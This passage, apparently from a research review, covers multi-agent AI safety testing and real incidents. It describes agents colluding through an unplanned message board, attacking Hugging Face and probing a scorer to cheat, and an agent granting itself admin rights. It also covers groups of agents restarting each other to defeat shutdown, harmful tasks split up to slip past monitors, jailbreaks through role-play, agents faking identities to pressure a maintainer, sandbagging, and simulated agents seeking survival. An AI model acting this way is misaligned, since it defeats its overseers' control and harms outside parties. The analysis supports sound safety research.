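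The 90% figure is specific to that model and those tasks, and it depends on how often the agents fail. If two agents each failed half the time, independently of each other, both would fail on a third of the assignments where at least one failed. The result comes from a preprint by independent researchers, so it needs replication on larger models.

The experiment is relevant to Anderson's recommendation that a monitor run on a different model from the agents it watches, ideally one from a different family. Bhardwaj and colleagues support using a different model, but found no clear further reduction when that model also came from a different vendor. Two vendors may use similar training data and methods, so a difference in vendor is weak evidence that a monitor has different blind spots.

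Anthropic found that agents also behaved similarly in open-ended tasks. In a writers' workshop with no assigned subject, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to create something impressive, over half of the agents built either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light to draw images) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to each other, but those working on similar projects still ran into similar problems.

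Anthropic calls these "failures from conformity". Reid and colleagues use the term "conformity bias" more narrowly, for agents that reinforce each other's mistakes as they interact. They use "monoculture collapse" for correlated failures that come from a shared or similar model. Having agents form their judgements separately may reduce conformity bias, but it won't help when copies of a model would all make the same mistake anyway.

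In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents flooded a shared system with requests. The failure combines a tendency the agents shared with an interaction through their environment. The agents wrote background programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. One program makes 108,000 requests an hour, so 22 would make about 2.4 million, the number in the most extreme run Anthropic reported. The system accepted only about one in every 20,000 of those requests.

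A tactic that looked sensible for one agent became a problem when many agents chose it. Researchers could measure how much the shared queue contributed by giving each agent its own queue with an equal share of the capacity and keeping the total number of jobs the same. Anthropic suggests that a central forum might prevent the flood by letting agents agree on rules, although this would depend on the agents' instructions and willingness to cooperate.

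A test can separate the effect of shared blind spots from the effect of interaction by adding one more condition. Suppose three copies of a model review a software change, and each copy misses a dangerous flaw 10% of the time when working alone.

| Condition | Chance that all three miss the flaw |
|---|---|
| Calculated as if the reviewers failed independently | 0.1% |
| Measured with the reviewers working separately | 6% |
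| Measured with the reviewers discussing the change | 9% |

In this invented example, correlated failure adds 5.9 percentage points and interaction adds another 3. Stopping the discussion would therefore lower the rate only from 9% to 6%. Without the middle row, a researcher might attribute the entire difference between 0.1% and 9% to the discussion.

### Can tests of single agents be enough?

Single-agent tests are cheaper and easier to repeat than multi-agent tests, and they can measure skills that a multi-agent failure would require. The 2025 survey made this argument but described two situations where it does not hold. Some failures develop only over many interactions, through feedback that is hard to predict. Others have no reliable measure of partial success. For example, testing a model's coding and its knowledge of version control does not show whether several copies could finish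 a large project. In CooperBench, pairs of the strongest agents succeeded about half as often as one agent that built both features.

Single-agent tests can also measure some kinds of social influence. Reid and colleagues describe tests that give a model a factual question along with invented answers from its peers. Researchers can vary how many peers disagree with the model to find out how large a majority it takes to make the model abandon a correct answer. The test is precise and uses few resources because no other agent needs to be running. However, the invented answers don't change in response to the model, so the test misses any feedback between the model and its peers.

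Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that the safety properties of individual agents often fail to carry over to groups. One example is corrigibility, which means that people can correct an agent or shut it down. Anderson cites a study by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that a group of corrigible agents may not be corrigible as a whole.

In a hypothetical system, two agents each stop immediately when an operator tells them to, so both pass an individual shutdown test. Each also restarts any colleague that has stopped responding, a common way to keep a service running. If the operator stops one agent, the other restarts it, and the restarted agent does the same when the operator stops the second. The operator therefore can't shut down the pair by stopping them one at a time, although either agent would stay off if it were running alone.

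Monitoring can fail in a similar way. Anderson cites Makins and colleagues, who found that monitoring each agent separately doesn't catch attackers who split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. A monitor may classify each part correctly and still miss the harmful task they form together.

These cases show that safety doesn't always carry over, but not how often it fails to. In Shen and colleagues' results, a newer model nearly closed the ethics gap in some settings but not in others. Anderson also cites a study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of misaligned ideas between agents is currently easy to mitigate. However, Anderson suggests that the study may not have reproduced a realistic spread.

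Anderson concedes that a single-agent test might in theory produce the same worrying behaviour as a group does. For example, researchers could show an agent messages in which its peers justify an attack. Anderson sees this kind of influence in the Hugging Face incident, but objects that such a test can't show how a large group would develop or what it could do.

The defenders of single-agent tests are right about inherited failures and about skills that at least one agent must have for a failure to occur in any form. Anderson's argument holds for failures created by combining agents and for properties that only a group can have, because testing each agent alone, however thoroughly, cannot reveal them. Amplified failures need both kinds of test. A single-agent test can show that the failure is possible and provide a baseline rate, but only a test of connected agents can show how much interaction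 raises or lowers that rate.

Reid and colleagues warn that testing one agent in isolation can miss correlated failures. They recommend giving all the agents the same cases and checking whether they make the same mistakes. Developers who already test several models on one set of tasks, or run one model repeatedly, could do much of this with their existing results. They would need to publish which tasks each run failed, because the average failure rate can be 2% whether or not the failures happen together.

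## How realistic are the test environments, and how does realism change the results?

Comparing connected agents with separate ones can show what caused a failure in a test, but not whether the failure would occur in ordinary use. How well a test predicts failures in ordinary use depends partly on how closely it resembles that use. Most multi-agent tests use simplified settings, and researchers have little direct evidence about how much the simplification changes the results.

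### From text games to live accounts

In written dilemmas and party games, an agent only produces text. Other tests give it simulated tools that return prepared replies, or virtual machines with ordinary software. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* grades benchmarks on a five-level scale of "environment fidelity", meaning how realistic the agent's environment is.

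| Level | What the agent works with | Example | Benchmarks (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Records of past interactions, which the model only judges | R-Judge | 0 |
| Emulated | A language model that makes up each tool's reply | ToolEmu | 1 |
| Sandboxed | Real or simplified tools in an isolated environment | AgentHarm | 34 |
| Containerised | Real software inside an isolated container | OpenAgentSafety | 4 |
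| Live | Real websites and services | WASP | 1 |

The sandboxed level is too broad to be very informative. By elimination, it must include both MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text games, and MobileSafetyBench, in which agents operate emulated Android phones.

The scale also doesn't measure stakes, participants or duration. Shekkizhar and colleagues, for example, ran their legal and business scenarios in containers, but with invented clients. Another test could give agents real email accounts but a pointless task.

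### Do realistic environments produce more failures?

Li and colleagues conclude that more realistic benchmarks consistently show more unsafe behaviour. Their main evidence is a comparison of OpenAgentSafety and ToolEmu. In OpenAgentSafety, where agents use a real browser, command line and messaging software in containers, harmless requests led to unsafe behaviour in 50–86% of the tasks where it was possible. The figure for ToolEmu was 23.9%.

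This comparison is weaker than it looks, because 23.9% is the failure rate of the safest agent in ToolEmu's tests and should probably be compared with the lowest rate in the other range. The two benchmarks also use different tasks and models. However, human reviewers confirmed only 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found as realistic. If that share applied to the safest agent, its failure rate would fall to about 16% and the gap would widen.

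Realism alone doesn't determine the result, since some sandboxed tests find rates of harmful behaviour as high as those in containers. GPT-4o completed 48–55% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks without a jailbreak, and PsySafe recorded dangerous behaviour in 98–100% of cases under one attack.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that Li and colleagues ran to see whether four benchmarks rank models in the same order. They tested twelve models on AgentDojo, which is containerised, and InjecAgent, which is sandboxed. Both benchmarks hide malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. For every model, the reported attack success rate was higher on AgentDojo, where it ranged from 40% to 100%, than on InjecAgent, where it was zero for ten of the twelve. Although both benchmarks test the same type of risk, their attacks and tasks differ.

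The AgentDojo scores need checking, however. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had a 100% attack success rate, even though none of the 50 InjecAgent attacks worked on them. Li and colleagues explain that these capable agents follow every instruction, including the malicious ones. But they calculate the success rate as one minus a "security" score. If that score is the share of attacks that succeeded, the true rate for all three models would be zero.

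There are still good reasons to expect realism to matter. An agent with only a few simple tools may look safe because it has fewer ways to cause harm. The WASP paper describes a related effect, "security by incompetence", in which agents start to follow an attacker's instructions but can't complete them. A realistic environment could therefore reduce how often agents complete harmful actions, since real software is harder to use.

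The two comparisons don't show whether fidelity matters for groups of agents, because none of the four benchmarks they use is among the audit's nine multi-agent benchmarks. Those nine, which include PsySafe, are all sandboxed, so comparing them can't reveal an effect of fidelity either. It is reasonable to hypothesize that the fidelity finding extends to multi-agent tests, but the audit includes no test of this.

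### Six agents with real accounts

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe a live test from February 2026. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging services, memory and tools. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine and files, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions.

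Every agent had an owner, but other people could write to it. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them by impersonating people, exhausting resources and planting malicious instructions. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, revealed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. Unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, and agents shared libellous claims. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise.

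One agent, Ash, lost access to its email because of a request to keep a secret. A researcher who wasn't its owner gave it a fictional password, which it agreed to protect. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, the researcher asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, but she kept pressing, and it eventually offered to reset the whole account, which it called the "nuclear" option. It asked her to confirm, then reset its local email program and lost access to its mail, without properly checking that the secret was gone.

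The delete function was missing by accident, because the installation was incomplete. A designer of simulated tools might not have thought to leave it out, and with it Ash could have deleted the email.

Shapira and colleagues also observed safer behaviour. Agents answered routine emails themselves but passed suspicious ones to their owners. They usually asked for detailed instructions instead of acting alone, even when told to be autonomous. The abstract mentions eleven case studies, but the project's timeline lists sixteen, four of them labelled "defensive".

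These numbers don't measure how often agents fail. Shapira and colleagues intended only to show that serious weaknesses exist, and one example is enough for that. The test, in which twenty experts attacked six agents, was also harsher than most ordinary use. The set-up went against OpenClaw's advice not to give untrusted people direct access to an agent's chat channels, although some real users will presumably ignore that advice too.

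The test was more realistic about tools and people than about agents working together. Humans initiated most of the agents' actions, and the incident with Ash involved only one agent. The test is therefore strong evidence that such systems can fail in a live setting, but only a few of its cases are relevant to failures between agents.

### Simulated towns

Emergence, a New York company that builds AI agents, took nearly the opposite approach. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's first simulation, in which ten agents lived in a virtual town for 15 days. The agents had jobs, kept diaries and voted on laws at a town hall. They needed resources to survive. The company ran five towns with the same rules and starting conditions, changing only the models.

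The outcomes were very different. The crime counts for Grok and Gemini come from Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds*.

| Model | Survivors of ten | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | No crimes, and 332 votes on 58 proposals |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 crimes, with every agent dead within four days |
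| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few crimes and no votes |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | Crimes rose quickly, then levelled off |

Claude agents followed the rules in a town of their own but committed theft and intimidation in a town shared with three other models. This is close to a matched comparison, because the model and the environment stayed the same while the other agents changed. It suggests that a model's behaviour depends partly on the agents around it. However, the mixed town had only ten agents, or two or three per model on average, so one or two agents could decide the result.

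Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and say the general pattern was consistent, but they report figures for only one representative run per town. Publishing the results of every run would show how much they varied. The ten agents in a town also influence each other, so they provide less evidence than ten independent agents would. The same applies to Google DeepMind's 100 agents.

The company released a second simulation, Emergence World 2, in September 2026. Qubit's Hungarian article *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes eight towns that started from the same state. Seven used a single model each, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the eighth mixed them. Barkley (2026) counts seven towns in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, perhaps leaving out the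 mixed one.

This time the researchers also staged three attacks through the agents' mailboxes, the public noticeboard and the town's shared places:

- On day 4, messages offered free credits, the currency agents needed to stay alive, if they ran some supplied code.
- On day 10, a false notice warned that human lawmakers were planning to shut down the town.
- On day 13, a search tool appeared that let agents read each other's private diaries. The researchers stated openly that it came from a hack.

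Barkley reports that agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. When the agents believed people might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive. In *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, Angelo (2026) describes agents teaming up to get around their safety restrictions.

The researchers controlled the starting state, the agents' roles, the tools and the timing of the attacks. But the press accounts describe only one 16-day trial. They mention no town without attacks for comparison, so it is hard to tell whether agents changed because of the attacks or would have changed anyway. The Grok town provides no data on the last two attacks because its agents ran out of energy on day four, according to Actualno's *Нова притеснителна симулация*, a Bulgarian news report.

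The company's claims of theft are also easier to verify than its claim that agents tried to hide their intentions, because theft leaves a record in the log that outsiders could check. Actualno reports that GPT-5.5 agents dropped grammar and shortened their messages, while Gemini agents' messages became wordy and full of jargon. The company's chief executive, Satya Nitta, regards this as clear evidence that agents were trying to be less transparent. The agents may instead have copied each other's habits, which would make their messages harder to read even if they weren't trying to hide anything.

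Emergence AI has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The website that carries its *EMERGENCE WORLD* advertises "verified, governed AI agents", and Verdict quotes Nitta arguing from the first simulation that agents need a separate safety layer based on mathematical verification. The company published the prompts, logs and configurations for the first simulation, and its commercial interest doesn't make the results wrong, but it is a reason to want an independent repetition of the second simulation before relying on it.

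| | *Agents of Chaos* | Emergence World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Six | Ten in each town |
| Tools | Real email, chat, files and command line | More than 120 tools in a simulated town |
| People | Twenty researchers talking to the agents | Researchers who staged three attacks |
| Duration | Two weeks | 16 days |
| What varied by design | Nothing systematic, since researchers chose their own attacks | The model |
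| Main use | Finding weaknesses in a live system | Comparing models over a long period |

Most of what agents do in Emergence World affects only the simulated town, although Akkil and colleagues call it "not a sandbox" because it receives real news and weather. The second simulation gives agents a tool for arson and a "theft" setting on the tool for transferring money. A real office has neither, and having these tools may lead agents to consider crimes they otherwise would not.

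### When agents recognise a test

A model shows *evaluation awareness* when it recognises that it is being tested. This matters most for propensity tests, because the model may behave differently if it believes that nothing real is at stake or that someone is watching.

Suppose that agents misbehave at a rate d when they believe the situation is real and at a rate t when they recognise a test. If they recognise it in a share a of the runs, the measured rate is

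a · t + (1 − a) · d.

If agents misbehaved 10% of the time in real use and recognised the test in 80% of runs, the measured rate of misbehaviour would depend heavily on how they behaved in those runs.

| How agents treat a test | Misbehaviour when they recognise it (t) | Measured rate | Rate in real use (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an inspection | 1% | 2.8% | 10% |
| As a game | 30% | 26% | 10% |

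An unrealistic test can make agents look much safer or much more dangerous than they are, and a researcher can't tell which from the measured failure rate alone. Business simulations are especially prone to overstating the danger, since an agent may treat a price cartel as a clever move in a game.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that some agents consider whether they are in a test, but it doesn't show how much this changes their behaviour. Prover-phi, which refused to cheat in Google DeepMind's experiment, thought the unsolved problems were an alignment test, but other agents refused without mentioning a test. Qubit reports that agents in Emergence World 2 discussed how to contact people outside the simulation, so at least some treated the town as artificial.

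The Scheming Propensity benchmark (Li et al., 2026) tests agents in realistic settings for behaviour such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. More oversight sometimes raised the rate of scheming by up to 25%, but the rate should have fallen if agents always behaved better when they noticed someone watching. This evidence is indirect because oversight is not the same as a test, but it suggests that agents may not always look safer when they know they are being tested.

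In a group, an agent that recognises a test can also tell the others, and a single message could change the whole group's behaviour. If each of ten agents has an independent 5% chance of recognising the test, there is about a 40% chance that at least one does.

To check whether recognising a test changes an agent's behaviour, researchers can vary the clues that it is a test, for example by replacing obviously invented company names with ordinary ones. This is better than searching traces for remarks about being tested, because an agent may recognise a test without writing it down. It is also better than comparing runs with and without such remarks, because the agents that make them may differ in other ways.

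Evaluation awareness is less of a problem for capability tests, where the researchers' aim is already clear from the task. The main exception is *sandbagging*, when a model deliberately performs below its ability. A realistic setting may also reduce sandbagging by giving the model fewer signs that a poor score would be useful to it.

### What realism costs

Realistic tests take much longer. According to Li and colleagues, an evaluation that takes about 15 minutes with ToolEmu's emulated tools takes about eight hours with a real sandbox. Long simulations use a lot of compute even without real tools. Actualno reports that Emergence World 2 used nearly 50 billion tokens, so ten repetitions would need about 500 billion.

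Realistic tests are hard to repeat. During *Agents of Chaos*, an upgrade to OpenClaw on 10 February fixed a fault that had often stopped scheduled tasks from running, so the agents' abilities changed during the study. An instruction to check email and reply when appropriate took several days to refine because the agent kept answering the same messages. Such problems are part of real use, but they make it hard to identify the cause of a failure.

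A live test can harm people who never agreed to take part. An agent with a working email account can send false claims or private information to anyone, and some tests have accidentally reached outside systems. Shapira and colleagues reduced this risk by using isolated machines and a private chat server, but the email accounts were real.

The best argument for controlled games is that researchers can use them to identify causes. Cobben and colleagues kept the rest of a story the same when they added numerical payoffs, so they could show that the payoffs led to worse choices. Researchers could not draw such a conclusion from two weeks of unplanned conversations on Discord. Controlled tests are also cheap enough to run the hundreds of times needed to estimate the rate of a rare failure.

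Defenders of realistic tests can reply that a precise answer is of little use if the game leaves out whatever causes the failure. For example, Ash reset its email because it had no delete function, a gap that nobody had planned. A short game also can't show how small changes build up over weeks, which is Akkil and colleagues' main reason for running long simulations. Li and colleagues support them, having found no benchmark that systematically measures how safety declines over extended use.

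Both arguments are sound, but they apply at different stages of research. Live tests are better for discovering unexpected failures. Once researchers know what to look for, controlled tests are better for finding out why a failure happens and how often it occurs under stated conditions.

### Changing one thing in a realistic task

Researchers can keep a task realistic and change one part of it to see how that part affects the results. In Scheming Propensity, removing a single tool reduced the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%. The high rate evidently depended on that tool, which a single realistic run would not have revealed.

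Anthropic's experiment with agents that had incompatible orders similarly used different models to repeat a conflict based on a real deployment. Emergence World's researchers can also switch off its news and weather feeds to test whether outside information affects the agents.

The incident with Ash would suit this kind of test. Researchers could rebuild the email account in a container and vary whether the agent has a delete function and whether the person making the request is its owner. Fifty runs of each of the four combinations would show whether the missing function, the stranger's request or both together made the reset more likely. Adding a second agent that warns against the reset would make this a multi-agent test, with the original version as the baseline.

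The same method could settle whether fidelity changes the results of multi-agent benchmarks. Suppose a group of agents attempts 100 tasks with simulated tools and again with real software in containers, while the models, instructions and attacks stay the same. The group behaves unsafely on 20 tasks in the simulation and 32 in the containers. Of these, 16 are unsafe in both, 16 only in the containers and four only in the simulation. If fidelity made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur by chance about once in 85 experiments. This would be much stronger evidence than a comparison of two benchmarks with different tasks, and researchers could look for the reason in the 16 tasks that became unsafe only with real software.

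## Would existing benchmarks have revealed the multi-agent incidents of 2025 and 2026?

Researchers can only vary the test features they have thought of. Three incidents in 2025 and 2026, in which AI agents acted against real people or organisations, provide an independent check on the benchmarks.

### Three incidents

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude coordinated the attacks by dividing them into small technical jobs for other Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate by itself. Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80–90% of the tactical work,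 while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

The operators deceived Claude by splitting up the work and also by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic describes this role-play as the key to getting Claude to take part. The agents exaggerated their findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check the results.

OpenAI's incident began in July 2026, while the company was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found each other through a server that stored software packages, which they used as a message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*,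 counted more than 70,000 messages and files. The three investigators, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI confirms in its technical report that the agents gained access to Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded private code.

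Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the solutions, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents had already worked out the secret codes that prove a task is solved. They didn't submit them because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. They were wrong, and submitting the codes would have earned them full marks.

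The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a smaller incident on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs that used Claude Mythos 5 and one of the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol.

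In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. An agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused its accounts, so the ten runs are not independent failures.

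Anderson describes all three incidents as "importantly multi-agent". This is less convincing for AISI's runs, because the pressure on the maintainer came from one agent using several false identities. Cooperation between agents was a separate and less serious part of the incident.

### What a test would have needed

A test that could reveal these incidents would have needed different features for each.

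| Feature | Espionage campaign | Hugging Face | AISI's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless-looking subtasks | yes | no | no |
| Agents meant to be independent | no | yes | yes |
| An unplanned shared channel | no | yes | yes |
| Influence from peers | no | yes | slight |
| A real outside target | yes | yes | yes |
| A task that is or seems impossible | no | yes | in some runs |

The last feature can also appear in a single agent, so a single-agent test with impossible tasks could show whether a model looks for forbidden workarounds when it gets stuck. OpenAI's training runs had already produced examples. OpenAI reports that in one run, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights and changed the time. It received a reward for this, which could have made similar behaviour more likely.

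AISI's results suggest that impossible tasks are only part of the explanation. A mistake in the instructions led some agents to believe wrongly that they couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

The next table compares the other five features with the tests that come closest to them. "Planted" means the researchers introduced the feature themselves, for example by telling one agent to mislead the rest.

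| Test | Harmless-looking subtasks | Independent agents | Unplanned channel | Peer influence | Real outside target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues' split tasks | yes | no | no | no | no |
| ColludeBench | no | yes | planted | planted | no |
| Colosseum | no | no | planted | yes | no |
| TAMAS | no | no | no | planted | no |
| Vending-Bench Arena | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| *Agents of Chaos* | no | no | no | yes | partly |
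| DeepMind's swarm | no | no | no | yes | no |
| ExploitGym, as designed | no | yes | no | no | no |

Most of the features appear somewhere in the table, but no test has the combination that occurred in the Hugging Face incident. The column for unplanned channels is a fair criterion because a designer can give agents a shared service that has nothing to do with communication and watch whether they use it to send messages. Colosseum comes closest to this, but its researchers open the secret channel themselves.

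In July 2026, ExploitGym accidentally had every feature of the Hugging Face incident, but its score could not have revealed any of them. ExploitGym scores agents on whether they submit the right code, so an agent that cheated successfully would have been counted as solving its task. The incident was discovered through security alerts and the traces, which suggests that existing tests could reveal more if developers looked at more than the score.

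A test with too few agents can also miss rare behavior. Wijk and colleagues describe two message boards that agents set up on 8 July, the second by an agent that didn't know about the first. If "tens of thousands" of agents means 20,000, about one agent in 10,000 started a board. At that rate, a test with 500 agents on a shared server would have about a 5% chance of producing at least one board, compared with 86% for a test with 20,000.

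This estimate is rough, partly because agents that find an existing board don't need to start another. A smaller test could also improve its chances by using only impossible tasks and giving the agents more time. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when they could spend more effort on reasoning.

### Named in advance or measured in advance?

Anderson writes that "none of this was unanticipated". He cites Hammond and colleagues, who had warned that groups of agents could develop dangerous abilities or goals that no single member has. He also cites *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, which warned about rogue swarms, manipulation of people by groups of agents, and attackers who split up harmful tasks.

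Some of the people closest to the incidents were nevertheless surprised. One of the three outside investigators wrote Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. AISI says it did not expect its agents to use their internet access against real people, or the behaviour to be so serious. These reactions don't contradict Anderson, because a researcher can name a type of risk without knowing how likely it is, how large it could become or which test might trigger it.

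| Risk | Named beforehand | Measured beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker splits a harmful task into innocent-looking parts | yes | yes, with two models and a set of test tasks |
| Agents collude through a hidden channel | yes | partly, with a channel or scheme that researchers supplied |
| Harmful behaviour spreads between agents | yes | partly, mostly with an attacker planted in the group |
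| Agents form an unplanned group and attack an outside organisation | yes | no |

The espionage campaign is the incident that existing research came closest to predicting, because Jones and colleagues had already tested tasks split into separate requests. Their experiment didn't include a real target or the operators' false story, so it could not have predicted how many break-ins would succeed. But it gave good reason to doubt safeguards that judge each request on its own.

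Weeks before the attack, OpenAI had more direct evidence about its own models than any benchmark provided, but it did not treat that evidence as a warning. In May 2026, an agent in training left a note on the package server asking whether anyone could upload a missing file, and other agents began leaving notes too. An internal team saw some of this activity later that month. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the server as a message board, but they advised that there was no need to stop the run. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or recognise its significance.

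### Anderson's four lessons

Anderson draws four lessons from the incidents and is more confident about some than others. The first is that safety properties often don't carry over from single agents to groups. The espionage campaign supports this, since each subtask looked acceptable but the whole operation was harmful.

The Hugging Face incident also shows that a group can have abilities its members lack. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it couldn't learn from its own submission how the scorer worked. Some agents therefore left behind small programs that would report to the message board once scoring began. Wijk and colleagues found that one of these programs sent back part of the command that ran the scorer. Agents risked failing their own tasks to get such information for the others.

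It is less clear whether the group made its members behave worse. One agent wrote that hacking outside systems was beyond its task but that it should continue because "peers doing it". More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined in. However, Anderson notes that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. He calls his claims about the incident "somewhat speculative" because details such as how much safety training the models had received were not yet known.

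The agents' stated reasons also suggest that imitation was only part of the cause. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They labelled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 25 as following an assignment or division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers; some agents received more than one label. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully, and the labels were produced by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

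None of the agents on OpenAI's board tried to alert a human, and only three to six appear to have considered it, but in DeepMind's swarm, most of the agents that noticed the flaw objected to the cheating. If most agents on OpenAI's board were already trying to cheat, the difference may be due more to which agents found the board than to how the board influenced them.

Anderson's second lesson is that failures may be more dangerous when many agents fail together. He is concerned about *context-dependent misalignment*, where an agent pursues a harmful goal in certain situations but has no hidden goal that it pursues everywhere. Such a goal could spread from agent to agent, or many agents could pick it up from a shared source, such as a company's code repository. A safety argument based only on the absence of a lasting hidden goal would not rule out either possibility.

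The incident is good evidence that hundreds of agents can misbehave in the same way at the same time, but it doesn't show why they did. About 95% of the agents ran on the same research model, many had impossible tasks, and all could read the same board. A shared tendency could explain much of the pattern even if the misbehavior didn't spread from one agent to another. Anderson acknowledges many possible explanations, which lead to different expectations about other models. His suggestion that correlated failures could threaten human survival is a conditional prediction, not a finding from the incident.

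The third lesson, that rogue groups will tend towards more ambitious goals, is the most speculative. Anderson gives three reasons for it:

- *Formation*: an agent with an ambitious goal needs more help, so it is more likely to recruit others.
- *Drift*: if agents sometimes acquire new goals, the ambitious ones may spread further because agents that hold them seek more influence.
- *Selection*: if people or accidents break up some groups, those with the most persistent goals are more likely to survive.

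He says the Hugging Face incident provides "mixed evidence" for the lesson and that drift is more speculative than formation. The agents looked for others when they were stuck, but they kept to the modest goal of passing a test. Being stuck on an impossible task is also different from having an ambitious goal.

As an example of selection, Anderson notes that OpenAI erased the original message board without detecting it and that agents later built another. But according to OpenAI, some staff had seen the board before it was erased, and the research model had been trained while agents were using the board. Agents may therefore have built the new board because the model had learned the habit, rather than because a persistent group had survived.

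Anderson's fourth lesson is that training agents to avoid one kind of failure can encourage another. Agents trained to cooperate may defer too easily to a group, while those trained to compete may lie to rivals or sabotage them. If developers reward each agent for its share of a joint result, agents may exaggerate their work or hide it so that others can't take the credit.

The evidence for the cooperative case comes from OpenAI's training records. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among subagents through an official tool, and it believes they generalised from this to communicating through improvised channels. In one training run, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. For the competitive case, Anderson relies on Vending-Bench Arena and on Anthropic's experiment with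 conflicting instructions. The effects of rewarding individual credit are a prediction.

### How fair is the comparison?

Both July incidents happened under unusual conditions. Anderson states that OpenAI had disabled monitoring and used models with reduced refusals. According to OpenAI's more detailed account, it had turned off its filters against cyber misuse and was not running the automated monitoring of agents' reasoning that it now uses. Ordinary security monitoring was on and raised alerts in June and July. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

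After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often models try to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models had the instructions and scaffolding used in OpenAI's products. The company's own preliminary results don't show what would happen in a large group. Seven attackers instead of 700 might be too few to sustain an attack, but in July a single agent found the stolen credentials and the first weakness that hundreds of others then used.

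OpenAI's claim that the incident resulted from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" is hard to accept for tests of this kind. OpenAI's agents had been sending each other unauthorised messages since May, and AISI saw some of the same behaviour in another company's model within weeks of the attack.

Incidents found during testing also shouldn't be treated as a sample of what happens in ordinary use. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, and it is unsure how far the agents understood that their targets were real. The espionage campaign happened in real use, but a skilled attacker arranged it, and Anthropic can only see how people use Claude. In each case, investigators found the incident because it set off some kind of alarm, so quieter incidents may have gone unnoticed.

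Comparing benchmarks with incidents on features chosen after the incidents is biased against the benchmarks. Suppose that designers had a list of 20 plausible features and room for five in a benchmark. They could choose 15,504 sets of five, so even a sensible choice would probably differ from the five that turned out to matter. A benchmark for teamwork in programming also shouldn't be blamed for failing to predict espionage. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by publishing a list of features now, marking which benchmarks include them, and checking how well the list matches later incidents.

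Fixes made after an incident can also make the next test less informative. AISI is tightening its controls on internet access and adding checks that every task has a solution within the rules. OpenAI has blocked the agents' access to the package server. These changes protect outsiders but remove conditions that led agents to misbehave. To find out whether newer models would misbehave in the same way, researchers would have to recreate those conditions, with impossible tasks, an overlooked shared service and a copy of an outside company's systems inside a sealed network.

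## What can a benchmark result say about risk in deployment?

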